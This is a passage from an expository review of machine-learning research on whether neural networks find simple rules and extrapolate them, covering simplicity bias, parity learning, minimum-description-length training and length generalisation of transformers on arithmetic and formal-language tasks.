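Subtracting n² from each output leaves 7, so the formula is n² + 7. It gives 107 at n = 10, although the examples stop at n = 5. As the previous section explained, other formulas fit the same five pairs, but someone who has studied quadratics has a good reason to try this one first.

In *Generalization Strategies in Finding the nth Term Rule for Simple Quadratic Sequences* (2019), Biza, Hewitt and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 18 trainee mathematics teachers, all with degrees in mathematics-related subjects, as they worked on nine problems of this kind, including one with the formula n² + 7. The trainees most often looked at the differences between successive terms, but they were more likely to find the right formula when they tried to relate each output to its input, for instance by starting from the square numbers.

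Even people with relevant training often fail to spot formulas. Biza and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which 147 trainee teachers looked for the rule behind growing patterns of shapes. When the diagrams resembled squares, 43% gave a full quadratic formula. When they didn't, only 24% did, and 45% gave a rule for getting from one term to the next.

Less familiar formulas are harder to recognise. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) describes an experiment in which 14 people looked for a law in two sets of unlabelled numbers, which were the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to orbit it. Four people found Kepler's third law, and a fifth came very close. The law states that the time is proportional to the distance to the power 3/2, so a planet four times as far away takes eight times as long.

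None of these experiments showed the same people the same function both as bars and as written numbers, so the results may differ partly because different people took part. Still, a small network trained only on examples of x² is more like the students adjusting bars than like a graduate who already knows the square numbers. The graduate's advantage comes largely from earlier learning, which the network has not had.

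## Whether training favours simple functions

Someone who guesses n² + 7 from five pairs of numbers relies on a preference for short formulas. If ordinary training gave networks the same preference, they should find a short rule whenever the examples exclude the other short ones. There is good evidence that training favours simple functions. But a function can be simple because it has a short program, because it varies slowly, or because a particular network can compute it with small weights. A function that is simple in one of these ways may not be simple in the others.

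### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a bias towards simple functions before any training. Their network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They chose the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up very often, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice if all functions were equally likely.

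To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and applied Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens strings with repeated patterns. All the common functions compressed well. This fits a general bound on the probability P of a function f with complexity K:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b are the same for every function. Each extra unit of complexity therefore lowers the highest possible probability by the same factor. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although this extends a fitted curve far beyond what ten billion draws can show.

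Applying this to trained networks also assumes that training picks roughly evenly among all the weights that fit the examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cite a later comparison that found this approximately true for many data sets and network designs. They also point out that researchers in the earlier work usually couldn't change the strength of the preference for simplicity, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalised.

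Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh units, for which a wider spread of random weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Choosing at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples did no better than guessing.

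The preference has to be very strong to have this effect, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. In the networks with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that training usually found one of those.

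These experiments explain how a network can do well on held-out examples, but they don't test extrapolation, because the training and test inputs came from the same set of 128. They also show that the preference for simple functions can be too strong, since the networks with the stronger preference most often learned a function simpler than the target.

The preference for simple functions isn't common to all networks, either. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with random weights across many designs and found that those with ReLU units computed simple functions whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, deeper networks and larger weights gave much more complex functions. Two common components of transformers, normalisation and connections that let values skip a layer, also pushed networks towards simple functions. Untrained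 versions of the language model GPT-2 produced fairly repetitive text for similar reasons.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum post that defends the explanation based on random weights, acknowledges that nobody has worked out exactly which measure of complexity networks minimise. One reply distinguishes the length of a function's shortest program from how complex the function is to represent with a particular model. The evidence from random networks concerns the second measure, and a function with a short program can still be complex for the model to represent.

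### Slow and fast variation

Frequency is one measure of simplicity that can differ from the length of a formula. Any reasonable function on a limited range can be written as a sum of waves, and a smooth function consists mostly of slow ones. Teney and colleagues describe earlier findings that training fits the slow waves in a target before the fast ones. This helps when the slow waves are the pattern and the fast ones are noise. But a fast wave can also have a short formula. For example, sin 50x varies fifty times as fast as sin x, but its formula is almost as short.

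Teney and colleagues tested the effect on sums of integers between 0 and 15. The network had to predict whether the remainder of the sum, after division by M, was at most M/2. A program for this task is equally short for any M, but a smaller M makes the answer change more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network generalised for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped units generalised for all three values after the researchers adjusted the scale of each unit's input.

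This is consistent with ReLU networks being able to learn the modular addition tables described earlier. Those experiments treated each number as a separate symbol, so there was no number line along which the answer had to vary quickly.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) let a training procedure choose the activation function for each task. For images, the procedure chose functions almost identical to ReLU and GELU. Activations that favour more complex functions did better on several other kinds of task, including tabular data, regression and the arithmetic used to study grokking. Predicting numbers from a formula is a form of regression, so the usual preference for simple functions may suit it poorly.

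### Low-degree functions

For inputs that are each 1 or −1, there is a precise way to say which simple function a network will choose. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

½·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁·x₂·x₃).

A function's degree is the number of inputs in its largest product, so this one has degree 3. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studied what networks learn when the training data leave out some combinations of inputs. Several kinds of network learned the function that fits the data with the least weight on high-degree products.

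Suppose the target is x₁·x₂, but x₂ is 1 in every training example.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Target x₁·x₂ | Alternative x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |

Both functions fit the training data, but the target has degree 2 and the alternative, x₁, has degree 1. A network biased towards lower-degree functions therefore learns x₁ and gives the wrong answer on every input where x₂ is −1.

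The reason is easiest to see in a network whose internal features are random and fixed. Any function of the form

c·x₁ + (1 − c)·x₁·x₂

fits the data. With d inputs, the average squared strength of a single input in the random features is of order 1/d, while that of a product of two inputs is of order 1/d². Standard training from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, which divides the total between the two terms in proportion to these squared strengths. Ignoring constant factors, the shares are d to 1. With 15 inputs, c is therefore about 15/16, or 94%, and it approaches 100% as d grows.

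Abbe and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with random features, if the target depends on only a few inputs and the units are of a suitable kind. The preference is weaker for ReLU units. They also proved that some simple linear networks with small enough starting weights ignore an input that never varied in training. The evidence for transformers is experimental.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on 15 inputs with the target x₁·x₂, leaving out every case in which x₁ and x₂ were both −1. It learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct for the other three combinations of 1 and −1. For the missing combination, that function gives −3, although the target is always 1 or −1.

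Another target function was the sum of the products of every three consecutive inputs in a ring of 15. This rule is short because it treats every position alike. Abbe and colleagues left the cases in which three particular neighbours were all −1 out of the training data, and the transformer replaced the product of those three with a combination of lower-degree terms. The learned function puts less weight on high-degree products, but it takes longer to describe because it treats one part of the ring differently.

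The preference was weaker in ordinary networks with several hidden layers, which kept some weight on the higher-degree products. Very large training steps could also weaken it. So not every network will learn exactly x₁ in the first example, but nothing in the data favours x₁·x₂ either.

### Why parity is hard for gradient training

A function can be hard for training to find even if a short program computes it. One example is parity, the task of saying whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. If −1 stands for a 1 bit and 1 for a 0 bit, the parity of ten bits is the product of ten inputs, so a program only has to list the ten positions and multiply.

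If the ten relevant bits are somewhere among 100, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible choices, but few examples are needed to identify the right one. On random bits, any two different parities agree half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 60 examples, the expected number of wrong choices left is about 0.000015. If the answers are error-free, a computer doesn't need to check the choices one by one, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Slightly more than 100 of these equations are usually enough to solve for the ten positions.

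Gradient training gets very little information about which candidate is right. Let y be the right answer, f the network's output and g the slope of f with respect to one weight. With squared error, the slope of the average loss with respect to that weight is

−2·E[(y − f)·g],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the part E[y·g] depends on which parity is the target. Since different parities are uncorrelated on random bits, the squares of their correlations with g can't add up to more than E[g²]. If E[g²] is 1 and there are N candidates, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/N. With N = 1.7 × 10¹³, a typical correlation is no larger than about 0.00000024, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is right. Averaging over m examples leaves random error of about 1/√m, so detecting a correlation this small would take on the order of 10¹³ examples.

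Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, prove a more limited result for a form of gradient descent that changes one weight at a time. It records the slope for each example with b bits of precision and uses every example only once. To reach an error of 25% or less reliably on every candidate parity, it needs at least on the order of

√N / 2^b

examples. Here √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 16,000 examples with 8-bit slopes. With 32-bit slopes it falls below one example, so the theorem says nothing useful about training at that precision. It also doesn't cover repeated passes over the same examples.

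The informal argument also assumes that the bits are random and independent, and that nothing else indicates which ones matter. Suppose instead that each input is 1 nine times in ten. The covariance between the answer and a relevant input is then 0.8⁹ × 0.36, or about 0.05, while for an irrelevant input it is zero. A network could detect that difference from a few thousand examples. Abbe and colleagues use this in a training schedule that starts with inputs containing few −1s and gradually adds the rest.

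The number of relevant bits also matters. If only two of 100 bits are relevant, there are 4,950 candidate parities, and a typical correlation can be as large as 0.014. Gradient training can therefore learn some parities, and a later section describes a program search that recovers parities with many relevant bits. But when the argument's assumptions hold, training can fail to find a short rule even though the data determine it.

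### Minimising description length

If ordinary training doesn't reliably favour short descriptions, researchers can make description length the thing that training minimises. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry values forward from each step to the next. They minimised

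|G| + |D:G|,

where |G| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:G| is the number needed to write down the data using the network's predictions. A symbol that the network predicted with probability ½ costs one bit, and one that it predicted with certainty costs nothing. Memorising the data would make |D:G| small but |G| large.

The description covers the network's units, connections and weights, with the weights written as fractions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.02234, which is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits because it is 1,117/50,000 and 0.1 is 1/10.

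Gradient descent can't minimise this total, because the length of a fraction jumps up and down as its value changes. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. They ran it on 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

One task was to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The search found a network with a single counter that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. None of the 500 training strings had more than 22 a's, but Lan and colleagues proved that the network works for any number. They also proved that networks from the search correctly perform several other counting tasks and add binary numbers of any length.

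The addition network saw only the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. At each position it adds the two digits and the carry to get a total s, and then computes

new carry = s/2, rounded down

output digit = s − 2·(new carry).

For 1 + 1 with a carry of 1, the total is 3, so the new carry and the output digit are both 1. This is ordinary column addition, and the rule is the same for numbers of any length.

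The best of the conventional recurrent networks scored 79.4% on addition and 99.8% on matching a's and b's. But even a network that got every predictable symbol right except the end of each string would score about 99.8%, because the test strings had about 520 a's on average.

The search had some help because it could use a unit that rounds down, which is the operation the carry requires. It also failed on harder tasks. On strings with two kinds of nested brackets, its best network scored 99.3%. Lan and colleagues had built a network by hand that solved the task and had a shorter total description, so the search had missed the minimum. On strings with one kind of bracket, their proof covers only which symbols the network allows next, and the network's exact probabilities were wrong for deeply nested brackets.

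### Why weight penalties can work against the rule

The usual way to encourage simplicity is to penalise large weights, either by their size (L1) or by their square (L2). Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, show why this can favour the wrong network. They built an exact counter by hand in an LSTM, a common recurrent network whose gates control how much of its memory it keeps at each step. A gate's value is always below 1, so the count can shrink over time. With an input of 5, the gate keeps 99.3% of the count at each step, which leaves about 61% after 73 steps. The hand-built network avoids this by using weights of 127 or more, but each of those weights adds at least 127² = 16,129 to an L2 penalty.

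They also trained LSTMs of the same size in the normal way, with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one had seen strings with up to 21 a's and worked for up to 72, but it failed at 73 because its stored count gradually decayed. It fitted the training data about as well as the exact network did. With the weakest L2 penalty they tried, the lowest total loss near the exact network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one. With description length, the exact network did better, at about 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one.

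The trained network had no weight penalty, so a penalty can't explain its failure. The comparison shows that adding one would have favoured the leaky count even more. But in the modular addition tables, weight decay favoured the rule because memorising needed larger weights. Whether a weight penalty helps a network find a rule therefore depends on how large the rule's weights have to be.

Abudy and colleagues tested whether networks that already solved a task exactly would keep their solution under further training. They used six tasks, including two kinds of bracket matching and a tiny fragment of English, and trained with different penalties. In a genetic search that could also change the network's structure, the error on matched brackets was 0.1% above the theoretical minimum with a description-length penalty, 7.5% with L1 and 10.7% with L2. The description-length penalty mostly preserved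 the solution or led to a shorter one, though on the English fragment the error was 2.0% above the minimum.

Gradient descent also moved the networks away from their exact solutions, but often only slightly. For matching a's and b's, the error ended between 0.2% and 0.5% above the minimum, depending on which penalty was used. Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength there, so a weaker penalty might have raised the error less. The experiment shows only that description length can preserve a rule once a network has it. Finding the rule still requires a search that has so far worked only on small problems.

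### Learning sameness or surface detail

Gradient training can sometimes find an abstract rule when a network has enough freedom to change its internal features. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to classify two symbols as the same or different. Each symbol was a random list of d numbers. They drew the training pairs from a fixed set of L symbols and tested the networks on new symbols.

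Four ReLU units are enough to solve most cases. If S and S′ are the sums of the numbers in the two symbols, the units can compute

|S + S′| − r·|S − S′|,

where r is a positive constant, and answer "same" if the result is positive. For identical symbols the second term is zero, so the answer is right. For different symbols, the second term usually outweighs the first if r is large. With r = 10, the answer "different" is correct about 94% of the time.

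Networks whose features changed a lot during training developed the same structure, with some units responding to the sum of the two symbols and others to their difference. An approximate formula from Tong and Pehlevan predicts about 97% accuracy after training on only five symbols, whatever the value of d, and their simulations agreed closely. Networks whose features stayed almost fixed needed far more symbols, and the number grew with d. Tong and Pehlevan proved an upper limit on the order of d², or about 10,000 symbols for d = 100. The two kinds of network had the same design and differed mainly in the scaling of their output, which also affected the delay in grokking.

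This partly answers the objection that networks can't learn to apply sameness to items they haven't seen. In the experiments on letters described earlier, a new letter had its own input, which training had never used. Here every symbol uses all the inputs, so a new symbol passes through weights that training has already adjusted.

The results also held for images of random patterns and of rotated shapes, where networks with more feature learning needed fewer training examples and handled larger images better. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, where "same" meant in the same category, the network with the most feature learning did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have fitted details of the individual training photographs.

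## Whether a learned procedure works on longer inputs

A network that can handle new symbols may still fail on longer inputs. Length is a good test of whether a network has learned a procedure, because longer inputs can require more steps without requiring new kinds of steps. In column addition, for example, sums of two-digit numbers already contain all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and longer sums only repeat them.

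A network that fits short sums can still get longer ones wrong. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, illustrate this with "quus", an operation that the philosopher Saul Kripke invented. It matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so a learner that has seen only numbers below 57 has no evidence against it. Memorising more sums wouldn't help much, since there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. If a network trained on short sums can add much longer numbers, it very probably has a step it can repeat.

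### Aligning digits and carrying

A transformer usually writes its answer one character at a time. To write a digit of a sum, it has to find the two digits with the same place value and work out whether a carry arrives from the right. In 49+07=056, the units digits of the two numbers are characters 2 and 5, and the units digit of the answer is character 9. A network could therefore learn to add characters 2 and 5 to get character 9. But in 049+007=0056, the same sum with an extra leading zero in each number, character 9 is the first digit of the answer. The network would still add characters 2 and 5, which are now 4 and 0, and write 4 instead of the correct 0.

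Counting backwards from the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the distance to the matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. With n-digit numbers in this format, the matching digits are n + 2 and 2n + 3 characters before the answer digit, which is 4 and 7 for two-digit numbers but 5 and 9 for three-digit numbers.

Many transformers also add a separate list of adjustable numbers to each symbol to mark its position. If no training example reaches position 41, the numbers for that position stay untrained, like the input for a missing number in the clock-arithmetic networks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained all the positions by placing short examples at random points along a longer input, and their models generalised to longer sequences on several tasks. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only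 One Length-Generalizes* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that any model that encodes absolute position can't do this. Even with every position trained, though, the network still has to find the matching digits.

Carries cause a different difficulty, because they move from right to left, while the answer is normally written from left to right. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on the last column. Such cases are rare in random sums, because whether a column produces a carry depends on the carry it receives only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. The chance that a digit depends on a distant column falls tenfold with each column in between, so a network can do well on random sums by looking at only a few columns for each digit.

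### How a small transformer fails in stages

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separated these difficulties in a one-layer transformer. The training data were all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which include every case that can arise in a column. But adding a zero to the front of each number reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.08%. The table shows how often the whole answer was right, averaged over five runs.

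| Training | Two-digit sums | Same sums with an extra zero | Three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 92.0% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Positions that mark place value | 79.9% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| Ordinary positions, both layouts | 58.9% | 44.3% | 0.00% |

Training on both layouts helped with the extra zeros but not with real three-digit sums. In the padded training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. The network learned to use that digit as a carry signal. For 241 + 320, where the correct hundreds digit is 5, its scores strongly favoured 0.

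Shintani then added training examples aimed at this error. These examples reversed the preference, while the same amount of other data did not. The network still got fewer than 5% of three-digit sums completely right, and it now often wrote the correct upper digits with the wrong lower ones. Examples that taught the lower digits together with particular upper digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, compared with 31–42% for a control group. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. In a larger, two-layer network, further examples aimed at those errors raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66.4% to 82.2%.

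These gains show that a score near zero can have several separate causes, but they aren't evidence of extrapolation, because they came from examples chosen to fix each error. A random held-out test would have missed all of these causes, because column rules taken from 80% of the two-digit sums are enough to solve the other 20% perfectly. Networks this small may fail in ways that larger ones don't, though *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that six other network designs, all perfect on sums of one to eight digits, became less accurate on longer ones.

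### Comparing network designs

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks for *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, the best-known comparison of network designs. They grouped the tasks by the kind of memory a program needs to solve them. Parity needs only a fixed number of states, however long the input is. Reversing a string needs a stack, which gives access only to the most recently stored item. Duplicating a string or adding two binary numbers needs a tape that the program can move along in both directions.

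The networks were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. The score is the average percentage of correct output symbols for the best of ten runs, and a score of at least 90% counts as success. Guessing gives 50% on all the tasks below except sorting, where it gives 20%.

| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
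|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sorting | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The plain recurrent networks solved all four tasks that need only a fixed number of states, and no others. Adding a stack or a tape let them solve most of the tasks that require that kind of memory. Transformers solved only sorting and a task that amounts to comparing the first and last symbols. Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail because their position codes take new values on longer inputs. In one transformer, the first layer's activations at length 50 resembled those at length 40, but the activations at length 150 were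 completely different from both.

Taking the best of ten runs shows that training can find a procedure, but not that it usually does. The transformers also had to give the whole answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps. The ranking of architectures also depends on the test. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues trained networks on strings that obey two rules, such as "equal numbers of a's and b's" and "all the a's come first". They then gave the networks openings that already broke one rule and checked whether the completed strings obeyed the other. Transformers did best on languages that require a stack or more powerful memory, while LSTMs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, did best on simpler ones.

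He and Wu reused the 15 tasks and the same training and test lengths but applied a stricter standard. They counted a run as fitting if it got at least 99% right on held-out inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, and as extrapolating if it averaged at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. Among the runs that fitted, 12 of the 19 LSTM runs extrapolated, all on tasks that need only a fixed number of states. None of the 19 transformer runs extrapolated, while 27 of the 30 runs with He and Wu's own design did.

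One design combines a learned controller with a hand-built memory. To reverse a string, the controller raises a counter by one for each symbol it reads and lowers it by one for each symbol it writes. The memory returns what it last stored at the counter's current value, but the controller never receives that value. As a result, only eight different situations can arise for the controller, and all eight already occur in strings two symbols long, so longer strings add no new ones. A network that reads positions receives new values whenever an input is longer than those it was trained on, and training doesn't determine how it will respond to them.

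The counter is made of repeating cycles, so it can count only up to a limit. He and Wu raised this limit after training, without changing the controller. Controllers trained on strings of at most five symbols then reversed strings of a million symbols without error.

The figure of 27 out of 30 excludes another 15 runs, on five tasks where the design never fitted its training data. Even with this memory, controllers could also learn the wrong rule. On binary addition, those trained on inputs of up to ten symbols learned something like quus, which was right on the training sums but wrong on longer ones. Training on inputs of up to 20 symbols nearly removed the problem, and these controllers got at least 99.2% of hundred-bit sums exactly right.

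He and Wu also found a way to detect one cause of failure using only short inputs. They gave some controllers the step number as an extra input, then shifted it to values that occur in longer inputs. On a modular arithmetic task, 33% to 55% of the answers changed, and the same controllers failed at length 500. On string reversal, almost no answers changed, and the controllers stayed exact.

### Short programs for transformers

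Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs. It uses RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops, and a program can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic on them. According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if

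- one transformer can do the task at every length,
- the task has a short RASP-L program, and
- the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

This is close to minimising description length, except that the programs are written in a language suited to transformers. The language affects how simple it is to copy a string. If no symbol repeats, as in "c a d b", a short program can search the original string for the symbol it just wrote and write the next one, so after writing a, it writes d. In "a b a a b", a occurs three times, followed by b, a and b, so the program must also keep track of its place in the string. RASP-L has no simple way to do that. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, with no repeats, copied strings of 50 perfectly, but those trained on strings made from only two symbols failed on longer ones.

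Transformers trained to count from one number to another did so almost perfectly on sequences twice as long as those in training, but only if the training sequences varied in length. On ordinary addition and parity, transformers did no better than chance on inputs just five symbols longer than those in training.

The conjecture has two weaknesses. Failing to write a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also objects that a short program may exist without being easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights probably mixes many computations.

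In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed the first weakness by defining a related language, C-RASP, precisely enough to prove that some tasks have no program in it. A C-RASP program counts the positions that meet some condition and compares the counts. Two counts and a comparison are enough to decide whether a string has more a's than b's, but no C-RASP program can add n-digit numbers.

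The proof for tasks outside the class splits the input in half. In any transformer the theory covers, the second half can receive only about C·log N bits of information about a first half of N symbols, where C doesn't depend on N. Checking whether two random halves of 1,000 bits each are identical requires all 1,000 bits of the first half, but log₂ 1,000 is only about 10. Whatever C is, N exceeds C·log N for long enough inputs, so the second half can't receive enough information for the check.

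Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner eventually succeeds on tasks inside the class. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer that is right on every input up to length n/2 and has nearly the lowest possible complexity penalty. The penalty leaves only finitely many procedures to choose from, and each wrong one fails at some length. Once n is large enough for inputs up to length n/2 to rule out all the wrong procedures, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n.

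Real training doesn't work like this learner, but the predictions matched the experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, using lengths up to 50, and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. The transformers generalised on tasks that a suitable program could solve, and failed on tasks for which the researchers had found no such program or had proved that none exists.

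### How long the training examples must be

The guarantee from Huang and colleagues doesn't give the training length needed for success on longer inputs. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on that length for transformers with one or two layers. They showed that for every long input there is a short one on which the transformer behaves almost identically. For instance, if the output depends only on the proportions of different symbols, a million-symbol input that is 60% a's can be replaced by a five-symbol input with three a's. Two transformers that agree on all the short inputs must then nearly agree on the long ones.

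For one layer, the required length is at most a constant multiple of the larger of two terms. The first depends on numerical precision. The second grows as the sixth power of the number of different symbols and the inverse square of the allowed error, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies it by 64, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by 4.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general formula can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program once one count can depend on another. They showed how to turn any equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution. If such a formula existed, a computer could check every string up to the calculated length and find out whether the equation has a solution. But mathematicians proved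 decades ago that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

With fixed numerical precision, which real computers have, a bound does exist. Training on strings whose length is exponential in the program's size is enough, and in the worst case strings that long are necessary. Both results concern a guarantee for every program of a given size, so they are consistent with many individual tasks needing far shorter strings. The two-layer bound from Izzo and colleagues doesn't conflict with them, because it applies to a modified transformer and guarantees only approximate agreement.

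### Marking digits and writing out the steps

Zhou and colleagues used their conjecture to make addition easier. They put a letter before each digit to mark its place and wrote the answer from right to left, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became

a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9.

The letters show which digits belong together. Reversing the answer lets the network work out each carry from the column it has just finished. Here it has written 1 for 4 + 7, and since 1 is less than 4, there must be a carry. Most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits then handled the hardest 50-digit sums. With the answer in the usual order, none did until the researchers added many long carries to the training data.

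Other methods put the same information into the position codes, for example by giving digits with the same place value the same position. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) reports that such methods have extended arithmetic to two or three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. Shintani's network with place-value positions failed, but it used a simplified version of the method. As of June 2026, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still described ordinary transformers as struggling with longer binary addition unless the input marks matching digits.

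For parity, Zhou and colleagues had the network write out its intermediate steps. After each 1, it wrote whether the count of 1s so far was odd or even, so each step needed only the previous result and the next 1. Most networks trained on more than 35 bits then generalised to 50. But when the network had to find the most common symbol in a string, a task that a short program can solve, the intermediate steps they tried reduced accuracy on longer strings.

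Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that if a transformer's written steps use a fixed set of symbols and have a C-RASP program, the task must be one that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Evaluating logical formulas of any depth is probably not such a task. They get past this limit by giving each memory location its own label and letting the number of labels grow with the problem.

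They also record changes instead of values. Suppose that a location starts at 0, changes to 1, goes back to 0 and then changes to 1 again. The record contains two changes to 1 and one change back to 0, so the current value is 1. A transformer can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the latest entry. In experiments, both techniques improved accuracy on longer problems.

Researchers have also built repetition into the network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers more times to longer problems. These looped transformers did better than ordinary transformers on long copying, parity and addition tasks. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports tiny transformers trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep. Of 30 training runs on three tasks, 28 converged, and the resulting networks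 had perfect accuracy at every depth tested.

### Discovering the procedure or being given it

These successes are weaker evidence of learning when people supplied more of the procedure. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) supplied nearly all of it. Wei arranged the digits on a grid so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells, and trained the network on the correct result of each step. The network also received a signal for whether each cell was odd or even, and the program rounded every result to a whole number. With this help, a network with 321 weights learned to multiply numbers of two to six bits and then got every test product right, up to 4,096 bits. But five other designs learned the single steps perfectly on the same grid and failed when they had to repeat them.

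Papazov and colleagues gave a small network less information to learn from. They trained it to work on a grid by reading one cell, writing a symbol and moving to a neighbouring cell. The training data recorded what an expert program read, what it wrote and how it moved, but not its internal states.

| Task | Training examples | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested without error |
|---|---|---|---|
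| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

Only the computer's memory prevented tests on longer inputs. The records show every step of column addition, so the network did not have to discover the method. It still had to find states that explained the expert's behaviour, although the researchers had given it exactly as many dimensions as the expert had states.

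However, those records don't fully determine the procedure. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which extends the results to 5,000-digit addition and 1,000-digit multiplication, describes incorrect controllers that reproduce all the training records for binary arithmetic, just as the correct ones do. Training must therefore favour the correct ones for some reason other than their fit to the records. It doesn't do so reliably, since success varied with the training schedule and extra training didn't always help.

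The clearest case of a network discovering a general procedure involves a simpler task. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to report whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s (its parity). The training data were all 2,046 sequences of one to ten bits, with only the right answer for each, and the network then worked on sequences of up to 10,000 bits. The task avoids the trouble gradient training has when parity depends on a few unknown bits among many, because every bit counts and the shortest sequences show the effect of a single bit directly.

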